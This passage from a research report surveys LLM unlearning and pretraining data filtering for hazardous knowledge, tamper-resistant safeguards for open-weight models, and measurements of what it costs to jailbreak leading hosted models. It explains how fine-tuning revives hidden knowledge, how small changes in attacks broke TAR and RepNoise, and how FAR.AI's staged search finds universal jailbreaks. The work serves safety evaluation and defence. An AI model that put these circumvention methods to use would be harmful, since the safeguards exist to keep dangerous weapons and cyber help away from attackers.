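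They also examined a model after unlearning with gradient difference, a common method. At each layer, they converted the activations into word probabilities and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, the correct answer should be the more probable of the two half the time. In layers 18 to 27 of this model, it was more probable only about 20% of the time. To fall so consistently below chance, the model must still have contained some information about which answer was right.

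Their remedy, SSIUU, penalizes any growth in negative contributions, so training has to weaken the positive ones instead. After models treated with SSIUU were retrained on a tenth of the celebrity facts, accuracy on the rest was 15% for a Llama model and 5% for the Alibaba model, lower than with any of the six older methods. On TOFU, SSIUU's score still rose from 18 to 32, but the other methods ended between 44 and 88.

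Xiao and colleagues have a different explanation, based on patterns across all the activations. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs 4,096 numbers for each token, but these tend to vary together. A few patterns of joint variation, the dominant components, account for most of the differences between tokens. Xiao and colleagues argue that these carry what many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the thousands of minor components carry details specific to one text. All the unlearning methods they examined mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

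They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that n steps of retraining reverse in one component:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σ² × n)

σ² is how much the component varies across texts, and a is a constant. Suppose a × σ² × n is 3 for a dominant component. Retraining then reverses 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and retraining reverses only 3%. This may also explain why training on T restores V. The two sets share their dominant components, so repairing those for one set repairs them for the other. The formula assumes that activations respond in simple proportion to small changes in the weights, so it is only a rough guide.

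The two explanations are compatible, since in both cases unlearning adds a change that is easy to undo and leaves much of the original knowledge in place. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026 that focuses on methods that adjust the weights using gradients. They distinguish stopping a model from expressing knowledge, weakening its internal representation of that knowledge, and making the model equivalent to one that never saw the data. None of the methods they reviewed achieves the last, which they consider the minimum for hazardous knowledge. That standard seems too strict for a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, but it is reasonable for an open-weight one.

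### Copying the outputs into a new model

If the hidden knowledge is in the old weights, a developer can get rid of it by starting again with new ones. Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make cheaper versions of their models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues apply it after unlearning, in three steps:

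1. Use an ordinary unlearning method until the model no longer shows the unwanted ability. In their experiments, this took labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pre-training data.
2. Create a student of the same size with random weights.
3. Train the student on unlabelled pre-training text until its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's.

The third step reduces the sum, over all possible next tokens, of

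p(teacher) × log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

This sum is zero when the two models make the same predictions. The pre-training text still contains the unwanted material, but the student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the tokens that come next in the text. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains the teacher to give every next token about the same probability on the unwanted text. The student copies those useless predictions and never receives the teacher's weights, where the knowledge is hidden.

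Lee and colleagues tried this on small models trained to unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. The students relearned the missing ability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some relearned it about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. This held for up to 500 steps of retraining, or about eight million tokens of Korean in the language test.

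The student model is trained on the teacher's outputs and can't perform better than the teacher. In the arithmetic test, after unlearning with MaxEnt, the teacher scored 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After unlearning with RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch takes about as much computation as training the original model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

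new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

The copy is undamaged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, the old weight is 0.50 and the noise is 0.30, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. Distillation then repairs the copy until it does at least 95% as well as the teacher on the material it should keep, but does not restore the unwanted ability, because the teacher no longer shows it.

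More damage makes relearning harder but takes longer to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model was as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation. That is a modest saving when the original training took months. The saving in labelling may matter more, since filtering requires a developer to check all the pre-training data. If a company already plans to distil its model, unlearning first adds very little to the cost.

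The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 20 times as many weights as their Korean model. UNDO again slowed relearning for biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by about five percentage points. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. The researchers could use only light damage, with α = 0.25. At 0.35, the MMLU score recovered to only 37%, compared with 55% for the original model, and at 0.6 it stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

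Lee and colleagues blame their result with Gemma on too little training. Google had trained Gemma on two trillion tokens, and they had the computing budget to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the language test, repairing a copy with α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pre-training data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A large company could afford that much training, and Lee and colleagues expect it would work. Their experiments have shown this only in models with 100 to 300 million weights, which had to forget a language or a kind of arithmetic.

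### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), needs no new model. It directs unlearning towards the components that retraining is slow to restore. Before unlearning, the developer runs the original model on the hazardous text and finds the dominant components of its activations, v₁, v₂ and so on. The average activation on this text counts as one more component, v₀. The software then subtracts the K most important components from each list of activations:

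P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ) vₖ

The unlearning loss uses P(h) in place of h. For RMU, the first part becomes Σ |P(h(t)) − c·u|². If h is (6, 1) and the only dominant component is (1, 0), then P(h) is (0, 1). The loss no longer includes the 6, so training is much less likely to change it and acts mainly on the 1.

MCU alone helped RMU very little, but it worked much better when Xiao and colleagues combined it with two methods from 2025, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and CIR filters dominant components out of each update to the weights. The table shows WMDP scores after retraining on T, so lower is better.

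| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% |

The full combination kept the MMLU score within a point of the original 65.1%. In biology, retraining left the model close to the 25% expected from guessing, as one would expect if it had never learned V. But CIR accounts for most of the improvement. In cybersecurity, SAM, an older technique that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, helped more than MCU. V has so few questions that the gap of about three points between MCU and CIR alone in biology could be luck.

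Xiao and colleagues have better evidence that the choice of components matters. They repeated the cybersecurity test but subtracted the same number of middle-ranking or random components. The scores after retraining were 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. When they subtracted the dominant components, the score was 31.6%. MCU also lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining in two other models, from 30.3% to 24.3% and from 41.7% to 36.4%.

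The method is sensitive to K in biology, where subtracting only two components gave 36.7%, worse than not using MCU. The researchers chose K partly by looking at the scores after retraining, so the reported results may look better than they should. A developer who used the wrong K for a new subject could get less protection than without MCU.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to undo MCU's changes to the activations. It raised the scores to only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. This result adds only a little to the case for MCU, because the attack required a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone who had that copy would not need to attack the unlearned model. In cybersecurity, the attack also recovered less than ordinary retraining did.

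The researchers acknowledge that they tested only further training, not jailbreaks or quantization, which stores the weights with less precision and can revive forgotten knowledge by accident. They also retrained on fewer than 500 different sentences, far less text than the eight million tokens in Lee and colleagues' Korean test. According to their formula, minor components also return if retraining goes on long enough. They argue that this won't happen in practice, because the details in minor components differ from text to text and cancel out when a model trains on many texts at once. Retraining an MCU model on millions of tokens of related text would test that argument, and an attacker with the weights could afford to try it.

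## Whether leaving material out of training does better

Most unlearning is applied to models already trained on the dangerous material. A developer could instead leave that material out of the training data. The developer would then have to decide what to exclude before pre-training, and mistakes made at that stage are expensive to correct. This approach could help most with open-weight models, because users remove most other defences soon after release.

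### Why open weights are the hardest case

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't patch that copy. Experts at the AI Security Institute broke open-weight models about as quickly as weakly defended hosted models, and much faster than the best-defended hosted ones. The Institute has also seen less progress in protecting open-weight models, even in academic research. In December 2025, it reported early evidence that excluding harmful data from training could help, but said it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice.

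Developers could at least measure what a model can do after an attacker strips its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were doing this thoroughly. Testing the intact model is not enough, since its refusals may hide abilities that a downloader can easily bring out.

### Training without the dangerous texts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without texts related to biological weapons. The main part of their training set had about 410 million web documents, so they needed a way to find the hazardous ones with little computation. They used a language model to extract a list of 6,178 specialised terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics. They then ran a text search and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total.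 They could also use a small classifier to judge the rest by their content and return the harmless ones to the training set. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

The keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its keywords included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the search would flag a harmless page that mentioned both. The classifier was meant to restore such pages, at the risk of also restoring some hazardous ones.

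Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more scientific text and instructions. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that most unlearning studies use. These questions are easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

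| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword search, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keyword search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they rated the answers separately, and they kept nearly all their general knowledge. On the multiple-choice test, they still had about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from clues in the options rather than knowledge of biology. The unfiltered model was also weak, so filtering had much less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading system.

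O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, in two passes through 24,453 papers. The models withstood this, while the best defences that developers can add after pre-training failed with less than a tenth as much training. One of these defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model until its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the originals. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because unrelated training can revive hidden knowledge but can't teach new biology.

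The protection failed when the request contained the material. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this weakness for unlearning. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who trained the model further and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little unless the reader needs the paper explained.

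The researchers also tried replacing the missing texts with false ones, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. This hardly changed how well later attacks worked, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that training on text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a small share of documents to describe a laboratory method. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't require such information, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

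### Later work on filtering

Later research has mostly supported the main finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which filtering took orders of magnitude more computation to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It concludes that a developer could put dual-use material back fairly efficiently, but that this would be "still quite expensive for an adversary". An attacker with a developer's resources could therefore do it too.

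Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes such as animals and plants, and the data for the open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. Researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it further on the excluded genomes. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability this restored.

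### Pictures are easier to put back

Stability AI had tried the same approach with images years earlier. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it used a classifier to remove sexual pictures from the training set. Gandikota and colleagues found that this version still produced roughly half as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did from the same prompts. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Two weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a much looser filter.

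Many users stayed with the older versions, and others trained the new one on the pictures it lacked. In 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that offenders were using open image generators trained further to depict real victims of abuse. Leaving material out of the original training set gives weak protection against this harm, because a generator can learn a new face from a handful of pictures. A generator needs far more material to learn a laboratory procedure, and suitable text is harder to find.

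### Training against a simulated attacker

Another approach accepts that attackers will train the model further and tries to make that training fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. It begins with a model that has already gone through unlearning and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

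At the inner level of this objective, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, giving the new weights attack(θ). At the outer level, the developer measures how well the safeguard survived in that copy, L_safe, and changes the original weights so that the next attack will do worse. The objective averages over several kinds of attack. L_keep penalises damage to the model's other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L_safe and L_keep. The researchers repeated this process for 750 rounds.

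Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose one weight is 2.0 and the attack moves it to 2.5. If L_safe at that point rises by 0.4 per unit increase in the weight, and the developer's step size is 0.1, the developer lowers the original weight by 0.04, to 1.96. The same shift of 0.5 would then take the weight to 2.46, where L_safe is slightly lower.

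For the outer level, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text. This eventually disrupted the simulated attack from start to finish. A more obvious goal, making the attacker's training error as large as possible, worked less well. The model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

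They tested TAR on Meta's Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. The TAR version scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them. A model treated with RMU, the usual unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9% after the attacks. But TAR also cut the score on unrelated knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, this loss averaged 10.6 percentage points. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data, the loss on a similar test was less than two points.

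Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker only needs the best one. If 25 attacks left the score at 25% and one raised it to 65%, the average would be 26.5%.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR again, along with an older defence called RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise to make its refusals hard to train away. They used the designers' published models and only the kinds of attack the designers claimed to resist, and found that small changes broke both defences.

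| What changed | Effect on TAR | Effect on RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attack with different random choices, best of five runs | Over 60% on WMDP biology in all three attacks tested; the designers had reported two as failures and one as reaching about 45% | About as harmful as the undefended model at two of three training speeds |
| Standard training software instead of the designers' own | More consistent success for the attacker | More consistent success for the attacker |
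| How the training speed varied over time | An attack that sometimes failed became reliable | Not tested |
| Format of the test questions and method of reading the answers | From about 25% to over 45% in the first public version, with no further training | Not tested |
| Training on unrelated or harmless data | Most of the lost score came back | Most of the harmful behaviour came back after 100 examples |

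The first row has the clearest implication for cost. The original tests of RepNoise used the same order of training examples every time, so their results did not vary. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, so at $100 per run a successful attack costs about $500. The defence raises the price, but by much less than a reader would expect from a report that the attack failed.

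Qi and colleagues found that much of TAR's effect came from instability in the first few steps of an attack, and that the rest of the training went smoothly once they had steadied those steps. They also found that the second public version of TAR, which no longer failed when the question format changed, had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The last row of the table indicates that neither defence had removed what it was meant to, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had passed the same kind of test.

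Random variation remains a problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports three runs of one attack on RepNoise that differed only in their random starting point, with harmful-output scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. A newer defence, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5 under the same conditions. RepNoise looks better if only the first run is considered, but BECON did better on average.

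Resisting further training is also not enough to make a model secure. In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reported that attacks requiring very little computation raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with less effort. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) offers a common set of tests for safety under fine-tuning and tampering, which should make it harder for a defence to look strong merely because its designers tried too few attacks.

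### Making a subject harder to learn than if it were new

If a developer only leaves a subject out of training, the protection is limited by the effort an attacker needs to teach it to the model from scratch. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to exceed this limit by also suppressing the subject during pre-training. They removed medical texts from the main training data and, at intervals, used gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Further training easily undoes gradient ascent on a finished model, but the method seems to work better during pre-training.

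With one billion weights, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model with filtering alone to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The relearning ratio R is therefore above 20; it would be one after perfect removal.

Something in the weights must be making medical text harder to learn, because missing knowledge can't explain the extra protection. An attacker might find a way around it, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. Glarou and Jaggi also measured general medical knowledge, not knowledge of dangerous procedures. Their result is promising, but the figure of 20 needs testing by people who vary the attack as widely as real attackers would.

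### What the attacker has to pay

The attack that the filtered models withstood took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Training one of the models from scratch took about 15,600 chip-hours, or $47,000 at the same price. Someone with that much money and the necessary skill could train an unfiltered model of the same size instead of repairing a filtered one. Restoring the missing biology knowledge to a model this small therefore takes more than about $100 of computation but probably no more than $47,000, and nobody has established where in that range the cost falls.

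The upper limit on the cost rises with the size of the model, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens would raise the limit 100-fold, to $4.7 million. The cost of teaching one missing subject should rise more slowly, since the attacker doesn't have to repeat the rest of the training. TAR's threat model excludes attackers who can spend a large part of the original training budget, because they could build a model without safeguards.

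O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to become a bigger obstacle than computation. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make and suggest that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. But the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Text would be a serious obstacle mainly for subjects with few public documents. If an attacker needed 20 times as much text, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, they would need nearly half a million papers instead of 24,453, unless they trained on the same papers many more times.

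Filtering can therefore stop people who have only a few hundred dollars or don't know how to train a model. It probably won't stop an organised group with $50,000 and a machine-learning engineer from restoring what was filtered out of a small model, and it would hardly delay a state. The group might need more money for a large model, unless it could get the same help from another open model. Whoever pays to restore a model can also publish the altered weights, so that nobody else has to pay.

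## What it costs to break current systems, and where attackers go instead

An attacker who wants help from a leading hosted model can't retrain it, so they have to get past its safeguards. The AI Security Institute measures how many hours this takes its experts, and FAR.AI measures how many dollars it costs with an automated search. Both have found very large differences between systems.

### Expert hours

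In the Institute's best-known comparison, an expert took ten minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another. The two systems came out six months apart, and the comparison covers only requests about biological misuse. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, the expert's time would cost $25 for the first system and a little over $1,000 for the second. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

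The Institute found a large gap between companies, in addition to the gaps between biology and other subjects and between open-weight and well-defended hosted models. Using the same biology requests, its experts took much longer to break one recent model than another. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems. The Institute warns that progress can therefore look rapid or very slow, depending on the systems and subjects chosen.

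Companies also decide which of their products get the strongest defences, and may guard one model closely and another hardly at all. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular model is defended.

### FAR.AI's automated search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI put a price on breaking four leading models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the other 44 support the request, change its form or follow up on the model's first answer. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies quickly patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks.

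The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500. Both sets evenly covered the 23 techniques that carry a request, so the red-teamer could not use all 500 attacks to refine one favourite.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million attempts, so they used three stages:

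1. Each attack faces eight requests per subject, and stays in for that subject if at least four succeed.
2. The survivors face 24 new requests and need at least 12 successes.
3. The remaining attacks face all 72 requests. With at least 54 successes, or 75%, an attack counts as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

Three automated graders checked every answer. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details the researchers expected.

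| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

These totals count every attack that was universal in at least one subject. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks met this standard, compared with 6% of the random ones, so someone with the expert's experience would usually succeed with the first or second attack they built. The expert's advantage was mostly on subjects where random attacks already worked, which suggests that experience helped more in exploiting weak points than in finding new ones.

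No universal jailbreak worked against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. When the researchers sent their requests without any jailbreak, xAI's and Google's systems blocked most of the biology requests before the model started to answer. Google's system blocked almost nothing in the other four subjects, while Anthropic's blocked every request in all five. OpenAI's system blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but few in the other three subjects, so GPT-5.6 Sol must depend more on its other layers of defense there.

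Ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, an older model, and none did on Grok 4.5. In each of the other subjects, though, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The company seems to have fixed the weakness only in biology.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 is simply the money FAR.AI spent on the random search of Grok, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are worth less than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

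cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor

The imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors face another 95 requests, because it takes about 103 in total to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of candidates survives the first test, then

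attempts per candidate = 8 + 95 × s

In an invented example, each attempt costs ten cents, one candidate in ten survives the first test, and one in 50 is universal. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates, which costs $87.50. If duplication doubles the search, the cost is $175. If the attacker skipped the first test and ran all 103 requests on every candidate, the doubled search would cost $1,030.

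The real estimates vary in the same way:

| Subject | Grok 4.5, with first test | Grok 4.5, without it | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
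| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a much lower price of $24 for cyber requests on Grok, based on the simple division. Cyber is Grok's cheapest subject to break by that measure, but the most expensive of the four subjects that broke by the second estimate. The ranking of the models by cost is more reliable, since Grok stayed cheapest and Gemini second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

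The $14,200 figure is an estimated minimum for the average cost of finding a working attack by random search, not a measured price. A search that finds nothing still leaves room for a small share of working attacks, and the estimate assumes that share is as large as the result allows. A longer search that also found nothing would raise the figure. The same figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude is harder to break than GPT.

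### What the search could miss

The researchers checked the automated graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the true successes. If they missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final stage.

In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only 67% on average, too low to pass. Ten attacks did pass on Grok 4.3, so the misses were uneven. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks.

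The successful attacks that the graders missed probably don't explain the gap between the models. Human reviewers read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the two companies that did best. They confirmed no successful attacks, so the graders had missed none in those answers.

The prices cover only what the companies charge for using their models. They leave out wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 suggesting that jailbreaking the most capable models no longer makes their answers much worse, so those answers may be more useful to attackers than earlier tests implied.

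The most important attacks FAR.AI left out are those that learn from the target's replies, because searching afresh against each model would have made such a large test too expensive. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the results, therefore sets a deliberately low bar. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found attack of the kinds in the collection reliably gets dangerous help from it. Passing shows only that the model resists these attacks, but failing is more informative because other companies already use defences that stop them.

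FAR.AI recommends combining several such defences, including monitors for the model's reasoning and internal signals, and separate filters for requests and answers. It notes that the two strongest companies have worked on layered defences for more than a year.

### How GPT-5.6 could both hold and break

The UK institute got a very different result for GPT-5.6. According to the security website Penligent, OpenAI's documentation says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, and they seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

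OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes scans of certain conversations, systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and new classifiers that read the model's internal signals. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 chip-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about a million dollars at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Most of the added protection seems to come from outside the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessors when OpenAI tested it without the other layers.

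The repairs may explain part of the difference. OpenAI published its system card on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about. But the Institute expected similar attacks to turn up anyway, so the difference in method probably matters more. The Institute's experts can study why an attempt failed and change the next one. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance and used a single message, sometimes with a prepared follow-up. The model had no tools or long task in these tests.

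An expert team at the Institute developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. FAR.AI later ran all 1,500 of its attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

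At $150 an hour, six hours of one expert's time costs $900, about a sixteenth of $14,200. The comparison is rough because few people have that expert's skill, and an outsider might lose accounts. But it shows that $14,200 is not the minimum cost for every attacker, only an estimate for people who search at random among known techniques. The automated attack that broke Anthropic's filters for $330 and OpenAI's for $210 also learned from the target's responses, so FAR.AI's test would have excluded it.

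### Counting computation

Wages and prices change, and two experts may need very different amounts of time. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the arithmetic that an attack requires. For each pass through a language model, this is approximately

operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with eight billion weights needs about eight trillion operations to process 500 tokens. The total for an attack includes running the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges whether the attack worked.

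The tests covered ten open models with at most eight billion weights and used three kinds of attack. One uses ready-made templates, another has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third uses the target's weights to calculate changes to the request. Each attack had up to ten steps. The table gives the average number of operations, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

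| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Calculation from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of post-training | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, after its last stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

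The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort to break as the smaller one with the most demanding method, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker would naturally choose templates, which still worked on 94% of requests within ten steps, so the larger model was only slightly better protected against anyone who could choose the attack.

Later training sometimes made a model easier to break. Tulu 3 was most resistant after its first stage of post-training, and by the last stage the template attack needed only half as much computation. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to break with templates or rewriting, but easier to break with an attack calculated from its weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's safety training included only attacks in ordinary language, so it did not cover very different kinds of attack.

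The computation needed for an attack also depended on the subject. Template attacks on the safety-trained Qwen3 needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. A single average for the model would hide this difference, just as a single figure for Grok would hide its much stronger defences in biology.

None of these attacks was expensive. The most demanding kind took three to ten hours on one chip for 200 requests. At $3 an hour, that is 4.5 to 15 cents per request, so a fivefold difference between subjects would hardly matter. The method could be more useful for large hosted models, where attacks may cost enough to deter some people, but Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test those. They also left out attacks tailored to a particular defence, which could lower the costs further.

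### Newer rankings

Other companies have published rankings that partly agree with FAR.AI's. In August, F5 Labs (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93.31 to the leader's 98.00. This suggests that a developer can move from the bottom to near the top within a few versions. But F5's score covers security in general, so it doesn't show that the newer Grok would pass FAR.AI's weapons tests.

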